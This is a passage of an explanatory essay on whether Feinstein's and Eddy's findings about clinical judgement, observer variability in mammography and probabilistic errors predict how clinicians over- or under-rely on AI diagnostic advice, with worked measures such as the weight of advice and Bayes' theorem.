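# Feinstein, Eddy and the errors of clinical judgement: do they predict how clinicians rely on AI advice?

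## What it means to rely too much or too little on AI advice

Between the 1960s and the 1990s, the American physicians Alvan Feinstein and David Eddy documented that doctors disagree about what they observe, reason without rules they could state, and misread probabilities. Later writers sorted findings like these into lists of cognitive biases, which are errors of judgement that tend to go in the same direction. Clinicians now use software that gives a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a mark on a scan, and the software is sometimes wrong. The practical question is whether the earlier findings predict when clinicians will follow wrong advice from the software or ignore correct advice. Answering it requires defining too much and too little reliance and deciding how to measure each.

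A radiologist reads a screening mammogram and puts it in BI-RADS category 2, but the software next to the image suggests category 4. Radiologists use BI-RADS (the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System) to grade how suspicious a breast image looks. Categories 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 point towards cancer. The radiologist has to decide whether to keep the 2, which sends the woman back to routine screening, or change it, knowing that a 4 normally leads to a biopsy. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues based an experiment on this situation. They had 27 radiologists grade mammograms beside suggestions from a purported AI system, and in the main set of 40 images they made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

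### The four outcomes

Whether the radiologist should defer to the AI depends on what is in the breast. Researchers determine this using a reference standard, the answer they treat as true when they score a clinician or an AI. For a mammogram, it might be a biopsy result or the woman's later scans. The advice can be right or wrong, and the radiologist can follow or reject it, which gives four possible outcomes. The table's names for these outcomes come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how people use AI advice.

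| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct adherence | Detrimental override |
| Advice is wrong | Detrimental adherence | Corrective override |

A radiologist who keeps the 2 when a biopsy would have found cancer has made a detrimental override. One who switches to 4 when the tissue is harmless has made a detrimental adherence, and the woman has an unnecessary biopsy.

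The definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance each add a condition to one of the two detrimental cells. Over-reliance means following wrong AI advice when one's own judgement or the available evidence would have given a better answer. Under-reliance means rejecting or discounting correct AI advice that would have improved the answer.

Much of the research uses a shorter definition. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. This is a problem when a cancer is too faint for anyone to see on the image. If the software labels the image benign and the radiologist accepts that, the radiologist has over-relied by the short definition, even though there was nothing better to rely on.

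The longer wording is harder to apply because the researcher has to know what the clinician would have answered without the advice. Researchers usually find this out by having the clinician commit to a first answer, see the advice, and then give a final answer. Psychologists call this arrangement the judge-advisor system, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used two or more steps of this sort.

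The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) use only the four in which exactly one of the first answer and the advice is right. In these cases, a clinician can keep a right answer or switch to wrong advice, or keep a wrong answer or switch to right advice. When the first answer and the advice are the same, they argue, nobody can tell whether the clinician relied on the AI or just held the same view. On a scale with several categories, the scheme also misses some cases of reliance. Suppose the truth is 3, and a radiologist first says 1, then switches to the software's answer of 5. The radiologist has clearly followed the software, but the scheme excludes this case because the first answer and the advice were both wrong.

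### Why agreement does not show bias

Clinicians' agreement with the software is much easier to count than any of this, but on its own it is nearly useless as a sign of bias.

If software is right on 90 of 100 mammograms, a radiologist who accepts the 90 right suggestions and rejects the 10 wrong ones makes no mistakes. A radiologist who accepts all 10 wrong suggestions and only 80 of the right ones makes 20 mistakes, 10 by following the software and 10 by rejecting its advice. Both radiologists agree with the software 90% of the time.

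Splitting the cases by whether the advice was right solves that problem, but a physician and an AI can still reach the same wrong diagnosis independently, especially when the case is hard. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, estimated how often this happens by running an AI assistant in every consultation but showing it to the physician in only some of them. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations with the suggestion on screen and in 19 of 47 with it hidden. Much of the agreement in the first group was therefore probably shared error rather than deference to the AI, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

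Not every experiment makes this correction. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counted any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, so the count includes any resident who would have made the same mistake alone.

When a decision has no single right answer, a group of clinicians without AI can serve as the baseline. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared how often clinicians chose treatment plans that an AI had mentioned with how often unaided clinicians chose the same plans. The influence of the advice is the difference between these two rates, not the raw rate at which clinicians chose plans the AI had mentioned.

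A combined score for "appropriate" decisions can mislead too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right three times out of four. A richer display raised the share of appropriate decisions from 61.8% to 66.9%, but the share of wrong advice that participants overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. They had mostly followed the AI more often, which raises the combined score when the AI is usually right.

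Asking clinicians how far they trust the system doesn't help much either, although researchers most often do this. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 clinical studies. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 used self-reports and only 6 assessed whether the trust was warranted.

### The systems, and two forms of automation bias

Three kinds of software matter most for the evidence on reliance. One is computer-aided detection (CAD), which marks or classifies suspicious findings on medical images. According to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, CAD can replace one of the two radiologists who read each breast screening examination, sort examinations by their likelihood of cancer, or assist a radiologist during the reading, as in the case of the disputed category 4.

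Risk scores produce a number. The QCancer calculator, which British general practitioners can use, estimates a patient's probability of having cancer from age, risk factors and symptoms. PiPS-B14 estimates whether a patient with advanced cancer will live another two weeks.

Large language models such as GPT-4 produce text, for example a list of possible diagnoses with a reason for each. Cusacovich and colleagues tested an assistant that was built on this type of model and listened to the consultation as it happened. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, suggests that the form of the output affects how easily a clinician can catch a mistake. A clinician can check a marked spot on a scan by looking at it, but checking a fluent diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one. This is plausible, but Sánchez presents it as a hypothesis, and no trial in that review tested it.

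Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It takes two forms, and Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, designed an experiment to detect both. They gave 120 medical students nine prescribing scenarios, each with one drug that was dangerous for that patient. In the faulty condition, the software raised no alert about the dangerous drug and a false alert about a safe one. Students made a commission error if they followed the false alert and withheld the safe drug, and an omission error if they prescribed the dangerous drug that the software had failed to flag. Because students also make mistakes unaided, each did three of the scenarios without alerts.

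In the mammogram case, a clinician would make an error of commission by changing a correct rating of 2 to the software's wrong 4, and an error of omission by missing a cancer because the software left it unmarked. The absence of a mark acts as advice, since a clinician who expects the software to mark cancers will take an unmarked image as clear. Both errors can therefore involve over-reliance, though omission is harder to spot because the software made no explicit suggestion.

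Over-reliance describes what happened in a case, while automation bias is a tendency that might explain it, though not always well. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which people checked wrong advice, at least in the sense of opening all the information they needed to refute it, and still followed it. They describe this effect as "looking but not seeing".

### Two measures

For advice that is a category, such as a BI-RADS grade or a diagnosis, the cleanest measure of harm is the negative consultation. This is a case in which a clinician changes a correct initial judgement to a wrong one after wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, quantifies automation bias by counting them. As a rate:

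negative consultation rate = (correct first judgements changed to wrong ones after wrong advice) / (cases with a correct first judgement and wrong advice)

The rate of over-reliance depends on which cases are in the denominator. Suppose a radiologist reads 40 mammograms and the AI's suggestion is wrong on 12. The radiologist was right at first on 9 of those 12, but follows the AI's wrong suggestion on 3 of those 9. The rate is 3/9, or 33%. Dividing the same 3 cases by all 12 wrong suggestions would give 25%, and dividing them by all 40 mammograms would give 7.5%.

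The measure also can't detect errors of omission that occur when a radiologist reads an image less carefully because the software flagged nothing. It requires a first judgement made without the software, so the software's output can't affect how carefully the radiologist makes that first reading. To detect these errors, researchers need a separate condition without AI, like the one Lyell and colleagues used.

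A changed answer alone also doesn't show why the clinician changed it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), residents who changed a category sometimes said that the AI had shown them something they had overlooked. At other times they deferred to it, saying that they trusted it more than themselves.

For advice that is a number, researchers use the weight of advice. This is the share of the distance from one's first estimate to the advice that one's final estimate has moved:

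weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Say a general practitioner puts a patient's risk of bowel cancer at 20%, a calculator then gives 60%, and the practitioner settles on 40%. The weight is (40 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 20/40 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the practitioner kept the original estimate, and a weight of 1 means the practitioner fully adopted the calculator's figure.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that the measure includes the first estimate because a final answer close to the advice may reflect a large shift or none at all. If the advice is 60%, a practitioner who moves from 20% to 58% has given it a weight of 0.95, while one who moves from 57% to 58% has given it a weight of 0.33.

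The formula fails when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero. When the two are close, a small change in the estimate can produce a large weight. For example, a clinician who first estimates 20%, receives advice of 22% and settles on 24% has a weight of 2. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, had general practitioners estimate cancer risk before and after seeing QCancer's figure. The researchers excluded the undefined cases, 7% of the responses, and changed weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. Bruun, White and colleagues (2022), in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, also excluded undefined cases and capped weights at 1 in their study of palliative care staff.

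Average weights can also mislead. Practitioners in the study by Pálfi and colleagues moved, on average, about halfway towards the advice (a mean weight of 0.54), but they ignored it in 29% of responses and adopted it fully in 27%.

Most importantly, the formula for the weight of advice does not include the true value. The practitioner who stopped at 40% under-used good advice if the patient's real risk is 60%, but if it is 25%, the same move increased the error from 5 points to 15. Psychologists often read a weight below 0.5 as a sign that people discount advice too much because, as Pálfi and colleagues explain, averaging works best when the adviser comes from the same population as the person advised. But a well-tested algorithm may deserve more than half the weight, and a poor one close to none. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) accordingly treats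 the weight of advice as a description of reliance, and measuring appropriate reliance as a separate and harder problem.

### Four tests of prediction

With these measures it is possible to say what it would take for an old bias to predict reliance on AI. Finding a name for an error afterwards is too easy. If a radiologist follows a wrong suggestion, someone can call it automation bias or anchoring (staying too close to the first estimate or suggestion one meets). If the radiologist refuses a right one, someone can call it overconfidence (being surer of a judgement than its accuracy justifies). A list of biases long enough to fit every result has predicted none of them. A bias earns the word "predict" by passing four tests, and it may pass some and fail others:

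1. It gives the direction of the error, towards over-reliance or under-reliance.
2. It gives the conditions that make the error worse.
3. It picks out the people most prone to the error.
4. It points to a remedy that reduces the error.

Knowing that a clinician has a particular bias doesn't always tell us whether they will rely too much or too little on AI advice. Pálfi and colleagues list anchoring among the reasons people discount advice, since they stay too close to their own first estimate. But a clinician who sees the AI's figure before forming an estimate could anchor on that figure instead, and so rely on it too much. Anchoring therefore predicts the direction of the error only if we know which number came first. Base-rate neglect gives a clearer prediction. The base rate is how common a condition is in the group tested, and people who neglect it give it too little weight when they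 judge what a result means. Where a disease is rare, most alarms can be false even from a good system (this follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence), so we would expect a clinician with this bias to take alarms too seriously.

The same example implies that base-rate neglect should do more harm in screening, where few people have the disease, than among clinic patients with symptoms. A study would have to include both settings to test this.

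The clinicians most prone to relying too much or too little on AI advice may not be the least experienced. If overconfidence makes clinicians reject good advice, those whose confidence most exceeds their accuracy should reject it most often, and they are not necessarily junior. General research on AI advice is little help here, because 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowd workers.

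Trying a remedy is the most demanding test of whether a bias causes an error, since a bias can accompany an error without causing it. Cognitive forcing is a rule or interface step that makes a person think through a case before accepting an answer. If clinicians follow wrong advice because they have stopped checking, cognitive forcing should reduce detrimental adherence. Researchers also have to count detrimental overrides, because a step that led clinicians to reject everything the software suggested would eliminate over-reliance but also make them lose every correct suggestion.

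## What Feinstein found wrong with clinical judgement

Alvan Feinstein (1925–2001), a professor of medicine and epidemiology at Yale, argued that clinicians did not specify what they observed, how they classified it or how they reasoned from it well enough for anyone else to reproduce their conclusions. He did not write a list of cognitive biases.

Researchers who study biases need a correct answer to compare clinicians' judgements with, and according to *Heuristics and biases* (1999) they mostly take it from statistical decision theory. Feinstein thought that theory a poor model of diagnosis and mostly did without it. His findings are therefore harder to turn into predictions about AI advice, because doctors who disagree about a scan may not err in any consistent direction.

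### Treatment as an experiment

Feinstein's book *Clinical Judgment* (1967) starts from the idea that every treatment is an experiment, in which a clinician notes the patient's condition, intervenes and looks at what happens. Laboratory scientists have to specify their methods, data and interpretations so that others can repeat their experiments. According to Estrada-Mesa and Higuita-Gutiérrez (2024), in *La ciencia del juicio clínico de Alvan Feinstein*, clinicians assumed that their work was too complicated for that and attributed their decisions to hunches, intuition or experience.

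Suppose two physicians give the same drug to patients with "severe" heart failure, and one gets much better results. Unless both define "severe", nobody can tell whether the treatment or the patients explain the difference.

Feinstein wanted to improve clinicians rather than replace them with instruments. *Book Reviews*, a column in a British journal for general practitioners, quoted his book's view that "the equipment a clinician most needs to improve is himself". Feinstein wanted clinicians to agree on definitions of symptoms and signs and to check each other's findings. He even ranked reproducibility above accuracy as the critical quality of scientific data. Reproducible findings can still be wrong, since two doctors can make the same mistake, but it is hard to say how accurate a doctor is if their reading of the same scan changes from one month to the next.

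### Ten radiologists and the same mammograms

The best measurements of this problem came much later, when Feinstein and the physician Joann Elmore studied observer variability, which is disagreement about the same finding between clinicians, or by one clinician at different times. Elmore, Wells and colleagues had ten radiologists read the same films in *Variability in Radiologists' Interpretations of Mammograms* (1994). Howard, a co-author, described the study in detail in a Yale medical thesis, *Variability of radiologists' mammographic interpretations and recommendations for management* (1994).

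The ten radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, 27 of whom had been diagnosed with breast cancer within three years of the film. They did not know what the researchers were studying. They put each woman in one of four categories and recommended what to do next. Five months later, they read the films again. The table shows how much they disagreed on the first reading.

| | Lowest of the ten | Highest of the ten |
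|---|---|---|
| Women called normal | 16% | 61% |
| Women called abnormal, probably benign | 13% | 47% |
| Women called indeterminate | 8% | 33% |
| Women called suspicious for cancer | 9% | 25% |
| Women recommended for biopsy | 9% | 31% |
| Women with cancer called suspicious (sensitivity) | 37% | 85% |

All ten radiologists chose the same category for only 9 of the 150 women. For a quarter of the women, at least one recommended a biopsy while another recommended only routine follow-up.

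Comparing the radiologists two at a time makes them look more consistent. The median agreement between pairs was 78%, with partial credit for choosing neighbouring categories. But two people who sort films into four categories will often agree by luck, so Howard also calculated kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

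For one pair, the observed agreement was 78% and the chance agreement 59.5%, so kappa was (0.78 − 0.595) / (1 − 0.595), or 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The median kappa for all pairs was 0.47, which researchers conventionally call moderate.

The rate of serious disagreement also depends on how it is counted. In 19% of the women, one radiologist called the film normal and another called it suspicious, yet this happened in only 2% of the pairwise comparisons between radiologists. The 19% exaggerates the problem, because one dissenter among ten is enough to put a woman in the count. The 2% understates it, because ten readers form 45 pairs but at most 25 of them can disagree, which happens when the readers split five against five. Howard noted that using 25 as the maximum nearly doubles the 2%, to about 4%.

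In *The Accuracy of Mammographic Interpretation*, an editorial in the same issue of the journal, Kopans (1994) wrote that people in every line of work vary in skill and that this should surprise nobody. Skill probably explains some of the spread, but the radiologists who caught more cancers also tended to order immediate tests for more women without cancer. This suggests that the radiologists differed partly in how much suspicion they needed before they acted.

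Eight of the ten radiologists later met to discuss six films they had disagreed on. One film was of a woman who turned out not to have cancer. Three radiologists had called it normal, one probably benign, four indeterminate and two suspicious. One had thought it malignant because of thickening around the left nipple. Another thought that thickening and asymmetry were tolerable in that part of the breast. A third had called the film normal and was shocked to see the asymmetry on the screen. They also argued about whether some calcifications (small deposits of calcium) looked suspicious, although they agreed on what suspicious calcifications look like.

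The radiologists had therefore disagreed about what was on the film, what it looked like and whether it was worrying enough to act on. These differences should affect how they respond to AI. A mark on the image could help a radiologist who never saw the thickening, but one who saw it and judged it harmless would learn nothing new about the film, only that the software had rated it differently.

Ten radiologists reading films chosen for a study are a small basis for claims about the profession. Elmore and other colleagues later examined 24 community radiologists' readings of 8,734 screening mammograms. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Community radiologists vary widely in how they interpret the same screening mammograms* reports that they again found wide variation, and that the younger, more recently trained radiologists had two to four times as many false positives as the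 older ones. These radiologists were reading alone, so the results don't show which of them would follow a false alarm from a machine.

### How a patient's history changes the reading

Elmore, Feinstein and their colleagues then tested whether information from outside the film could change a radiologist's reading of it. The study appeared in January 1997, and the University of Washington (1996) described the effect as small but significant when it announced the study.

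Ten radiologists read mammograms from 100 women twice, five months apart, once with each woman's detailed medical history and once with only her age. The researchers called a history "alerting" if the woman had reported an abnormality, such as a lump or nipple discharge, or had a family history of breast cancer. When the history was alerting, the radiologists recommended more tests for women who did not have cancer. When it was not, they were more easily reassured about women who had cancer.

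The researchers also showed five of the cases a third time with a deliberately false history. On average, four of the ten radiologists changed their earlier diagnosis, and one changed an earlier biopsy recommendation. Five cases is a very small sample, and some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency, because radiologists also change their answers when they reread a film with no new information.

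This is the closest that Feinstein's work comes to an experiment with wrong AI advice. It shows that readings err towards whatever the extra information suggests. But a history differs from software's opinion, because a woman with a lump really is more likely to have cancer, and a radiologist should be more concerned about her even if the film looks the same. The radiologist's mistake is to give the history too much weight, or to let it change what they see on the film and then count it again as a separate reason for concern.

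Elmore and Feinstein's group recommended that radiologists look at the film and form a preliminary conclusion before they read the history. They said only that this might reduce error. Radiologists would still get the history, which can help them choose additional views. Judge-advisor experiments also have people make a judgement before they see advice, but usually to measure how much they rely on it.

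### Categories without clear boundaries

Clinicians who see the same thing may still mean different things by the word they use for it. Feinstein (1974), in *An Analysis of Diagnostic Reasoning. III. The Construction of Clinical Algorithms*, pointed out that a computer can store a temperature of 103°F but cannot report a fever until somebody decides what temperature counts as one. It can also store "substernal chest pain", but it needs further data and a rule for interpreting them before it can call the pain angina. Physicians routinely make such interpretations without stating the rule.

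Where one draws the boundary can also change how accurate a test appears. Feinstein, in *On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests* (1975), used data from a clinic where nurses felt children's skin and estimated whether they had no fever, a minor fever or a major one. A thermometer then gave the answer. Feinstein calculated the sensitivity of touch in three ways:

- If any fever counts as positive, the nurses detected 80 of 138 cases, or 58%.
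- If only a major fever counts, they detected 15 of 37, or 41%.
- If one leaves out every child whom either the nurse or the thermometer put in the middle category, they detected 15 of 18, or 83%.

The children and the nurses' estimates stay the same each time. An AI that grades mammograms from 1 to 5 raises the same problem, because its rate of wrong advice depends partly on whether researchers count a 3 as positive.

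Feinstein's remedy was standard definitions, but they did not prevent disagreement among radiologists in the mammography study. Howard's team drew on a standard vocabulary from the American College of Radiology when they designed the reading form. The radiologists disagreed about the calcifications even though they accepted the same criteria.

### Decisions that nobody writes down

Feinstein defined diagnosis as "a process of converting evidence into the names of diseases" (quoted in *Logic and Diagnostic*). Three papers titled *An Analysis of Diagnostic Reasoning*, published in 1973 and 1974, examined that process. The subtitle of the second, *II. The strategy of intermediate decisions* (1973), refers to the steps between the evidence and the name of the disease, which physicians rarely record.

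In the third paper, Feinstein proposed borrowing the flow chart from computer programmers to make these steps visible. In one chart, for chest pain, the physician first asks whether the pain is in one spot and whether breathing in and pressing on that spot both make it worse. If so, the physician feels for a lump. A lump where a rib meets its cartilage suggests Tietze's syndrome, an inflammation of the cartilage. If the lump is elsewhere on the rib, the physician asks about an injury, which would suggest a fracture. If the patient recalls no injury, the physician asks whether the patient is an alcoholic who might have forgotten one. The chart suggests a tumour only if the answer is no.

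If the physician wrote only "probable rib fracture", the medical record would contain none of this. A colleague who disagreed could not tell whether the physician had felt the lump in a different place or had assumed a forgotten fall.

Experienced physicians also change the order of the steps. Students learn to take a full history, then examine the patient, then order tests. When a patient complains of a sore throat, an experienced physician usually looks at the throat straight away. In Feinstein's example of a patient whose throat is closing, it takes six steps to decide to open the windpipe in the textbook order and four in the experienced physician's order. Feinstein approved of such shortcuts, but objected that every physician took different ones, called them "judgment" or "experience", and could rarely show a researcher, a student or a programmer how the shortcuts worked.

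Feinstein wanted a flow chart to come with a justification, because scientific reasoning requires "not merely that decisions be reached, but that each decision be justified", with evidence or with a principle. As an example, Feinstein drew a chart for a driver at a traffic light and attached nine numbered notes. One explains that drivers slow down at a yellow light because it is brief and a red one follows. Others deal with exceptions, such as an ambulance on an emergency call. Feinstein argued that a flow chart without such notes is an arbitrary set of rules. Once clinicians have accepted the justification, they can use the chart without rereading the notes, much as they use a laboratory test that others have validated.

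This justification rule could apply equally to a clinician who accepts or rejects AI advice. It would have been hard to follow even in 1974, when, as Feinstein conceded, almost all the existing clinical charts were new, unproved and published without supporting evidence. Feinstein's paper also does not address the possibility that a physician decides first and thinks of the reason afterwards. The rule lets a colleague check the stated reason, but it can't guarantee that this reason led to the decision.

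### The case against Bayesian diagnosis

By the 1970s, other researchers had a rival way of making diagnosis explicit. They started with the base rate of each disease and applied Bayes' theorem to each symptom or test result. Feinstein saw the appeal of this method because it specifies both the data and the calculation, which physicians were failing to do. He warned that if physicians rejected it completely, they would lose a chance to improve their reasoning.

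The 1974 paper nevertheless argued that it had two "insurmountable handicaps". The first is that it can only show that a disease is likely. A calculation might give a patient an 85% chance of lung cancer, whereas a biopsy can show the cancer itself. The second is that it goes directly from symptoms to the name of a disease, without tracing how damage in the body produced the symptoms. It therefore skips the intermediate decisions that Feinstein wanted physicians to set out.

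Feinstein also doubted that naming the disease is enough to decide treatment. At the time, a physician who suspected a heart attack gave morphine for the pain and other drugs for shock or an irregular heartbeat, and the only treatment for the heart attack itself was bed rest. An accurate probability of a heart attack would not have settled most of those decisions.

The reviewer of *Clinical Judgment* had already objected to the first of these arguments. The reviewer wrote that Feinstein left Bayes out on purpose because he believed biopsies, X-rays and laboratory tests can make a diagnosis absolutely precise, and that most general practitioners did not share this belief. The objection is strong because a general practitioner can't send every patient with a cough for a biopsy. The practitioner has to judge the probability of cancer to decide who needs one, even if the biopsy later settles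 the diagnosis.

Feinstein understood how much the base rate matters in diagnosis. The 1975 paper works through a cancer test that detects 95% of cancers and correctly clears 85% of people without cancer. If 150 people in 100,000 have the disease, the test finds about 142 of them, but it also gives a false alarm to nearly 15,000 healthy people, so someone with a positive result has less than a 1% chance of having cancer. Feinstein nevertheless thought that probability was the wrong centre for a science of diagnosis, and still held this view in 1994, in a paper titled *Clinical Judgment Revisited: The Distraction of Quantitative Models*. Eddy (1982), by contrast, argued that physicians' errors with probability threatened the quality of care.

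Both handicaps apply to a modern risk score, which gives a percentage without demonstrating the disease or explaining the symptoms. If clinicians want a diagnosis to do both, as Feinstein did, they will probably give the score too little weight even when it is accurate. This under-reliance would come more from their view of what counts as evidence than from an error in reasoning.

### The outcome one would regret most

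Feinstein also described how clinicians choose when they do not calculate. In *The 'chagrin factor' and qualitative decision analysis* (1985), he used the term "chagrin factor" for choosing to avoid the outcome one would most regret.

Suppose a radiologist thinks a woman has a 2% chance of cancer, and considers missing a cancer 30 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A decision analyst would multiply each harm by its probability. The expected harm is 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 without a biopsy and 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 with one, so the analyst would advise against the biopsy. A radiologist guided by chagrin would compare only the 30 with the 1 and order the biopsy, even if the chance of cancer were 0.2%.

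This predicts that when AI software flags a cancer the radiologist does not see, the radiologist will tend to follow it even when it is wrong, because dismissing the warning risks the worst regret. If the software flags nothing but the radiologist is worried, the radiologist will tend to ignore it even when it is right. The wish to avoid regret would then lead to over-reliance on alarms and under-reliance on reassurance, and the effect should be strongest where one mistake is much worse than the other.

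To make this prediction, researchers would have to establish before the experiment what the clinician would regret. A radiologist whose clinic keeps complaining about unnecessary biopsies may dread another false alarm, and would then be less willing to recommend a biopsy.

### When a test helps to decide its own accuracy

Feinstein's work with David Ransohoff concerns mistakes researchers make when they evaluate a test, such as trying it on the wrong people. In the 1975 paper, Feinstein imagined a supposed cancer test that really detects malnutrition. The test looks excellent when researchers compare hospital patients with advanced cancer to healthy hospital staff. But in ordinary use, it misses well-nourished people with early cancers and gives false positives for malnourished people who have had strokes.

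In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein argued that a study of a diagnostic test needs a broad range of people both with and without the disease. They also argued that researchers must interpret the test and establish the true diagnosis independently, because a test will look better than it is if its result influences the diagnosis used to score it. They thought these precautions might have prevented the early enthusiasm and later disappointment over two tests, including the carcinoembryonic antigen blood test for cancer. These problems now have standard names. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman's *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* lists spectrum bias, which comes from the choice of patients; incorporation bias, in which the test result forms part of the reference standard; and verification bias, in which the test result affects who gets the definitive test.

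Verification bias can make an AI look better than it is and a clinician who disagrees with it look worse. For example, software might mark 8 of the 10 women who have breast cancer in a group of 1,000. If only the marked women have biopsies, and the researchers count everyone else as healthy, the software appears to have found 8 cancers out of 8 instead of 8 out of 10. If a radiologist correctly suspected cancer in one of the two women it missed, the researchers would record that as rejecting correct advice.

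The 1978 paper is therefore about research method, and it predicts errors in studies of reliance more than errors by clinicians. The mammography studies are about observation, the flow charts about reasoning, and the chagrin factor about regret. Only the study of patients' histories and the chagrin factor indicate which way a clinician will err when an AI gives advice. Observer variability and unstated reasoning do not, but they mean that a clinician may have no stable reading, or no explicit argument, to weigh against the software's answer.

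## What Eddy found about physicians and probability

David Eddy, who had a medical degree and a doctorate in applied mathematics, studied how clinicians can misjudge the probability of disease after a positive test, even when they agree about what is on the film. In *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine* (1982), he examined how physicians interpret a woman's mammogram when deciding whether to biopsy a lump in her breast.

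### The mammogram problem

Suppose a physician examines the woman and puts the chance of cancer at 1%. Her mammogram then comes back positive. The test is positive in 80% of women who have cancer (its sensitivity) and in 9.6% of women who do not (its false-positive rate). How likely is it that she has cancer?

Bayes' theorem gives the answer. In the formula, P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given":

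P(cancer | positive) = P(cancer) × P(positive | cancer) / [P(cancer) × P(positive | cancer) + P(no cancer) × P(positive | no cancer)]

The numerator is the chance that a woman has cancer and tests positive. The denominator adds the chance that she has no cancer and tests positive anyway, so the fraction is the share of positive results that come from women with cancer. With the numbers above:

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 = 7.8%

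Many writers give 7.7% instead, which is the result with a sensitivity of 79.2%. That was Eddy's own figure, according to *Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry* (Galloway, 2011). Rounding it to 80% gives 7.8%. Later writers also changed the patient, who had a lump in Eddy's version. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) made her a 40-year-old at a routine screening.

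The answer is easier to see with 10,000 women in place of one:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive mammogram | 80 | 950 | 1,030 |
| Negative mammogram | 20 | 8,950 | 8,970 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,030 women with a positive mammogram, 80 have cancer, which is again 7.8%. The test misclassifies a much smaller proportion of healthy women than of women with cancer, but there are 99 times as many healthy women.

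Eddy reported that about 95 out of 100 physicians put the probability near 75%, almost ten times too high. This is one of the most quoted results in medical psychology, but Eddy described the respondents only as "an informal group of approximately 100 physicians", so their specialties and how he chose them are unknown. The 95% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many physicians in general make the mistake.

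### The inverse error

Eddy proposed that most of these physicians had confused the chance of a positive test given cancer with the chance of cancer given a positive test. This is the inverse error. In the table, the first probability is 80 out of the 100 women with cancer, or 80%, which is close to an answer of 75%. The second is 80 out of the 1,030 women with a positive result, or about 8%.

*How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts* (Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, 2004) describes an earlier experiment at Harvard Medical School that fits this explanation. Casscells and colleagues told 60 students and physicians that a disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and that the test for it has a false-positive rate of 5%, then asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive has the disease. The right answer is about 2% if the test catches nearly every case. Eleven people gave that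 answer, and 27 said 95%. The 27 had probably read "5% of healthy people test positive" as "5% of people who test positive are healthy".

Eddy also found the error in medical textbooks and journals. One article he quoted noted that mammograms miss about one cancer in five, and concluded that if a surgeon puts off a biopsy after a negative mammogram, there is a one in five chance that the woman has cancer. For the women in the table, the real chance is 20 in 8,970, or about 0.2%.

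Loose vocabulary makes the mistake easier. Eddy pointed out that medical authors used "accuracy" for several different quantities. As a technical term, it usually means the share of all results that are correct. Eisenberg, in *Accuracy and predictive values in clinical decisionmaking*, shows that this share moves from the test's sensitivity towards its specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears) as the disease becomes rarer. Eddy's mammogram is 90% accurate in this sense when 1% of the women have cancer. A physician who takes "90% accurate" to mean that 90% of positive results are right has made the inverse error.

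"False-positive rate" has the same problem. *When Doctors Meet Numbers* (Berwick, Fineberg and Weinstein, 1981) reports a multiple-choice test of 281 medical students and physicians, who disagreed on what the term meant. The researchers counted it as the share of healthy people who test positive, but conceded that some authorities define it as the share of positive results that are false. The rate for Eddy's mammogram is 9.6% under the first definition and 92% under the second. On a question much like the Harvard one, 65% of the research physicians answered correctly, compared with 21% of the practising physicians and the 20% expected from guessing at random among five options.

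The inverse error makes a more exact prediction than "physicians overestimate". Someone who makes it will give the same answer however common the disease is, while the right answer changes a great deal:

| Base rate | Chance of cancer after a positive result | Answer from the inverse error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 80% |
| 10% | 48% | 80% |
| 32% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 89% | 80% |

If the positive result comes from AI software, the inverse error, like base-rate neglect, should lead a clinician to take alarms too seriously in screening. But in a clinic where half the patients have the disease, it should lead the same clinician to trust them slightly too little. The inverse error therefore meets the first two of the four tests of prediction, since it gives a direction and a condition. Researchers have since given radiologists Eddy's problem with CAD output in place of the mammogram.

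### What later studies found

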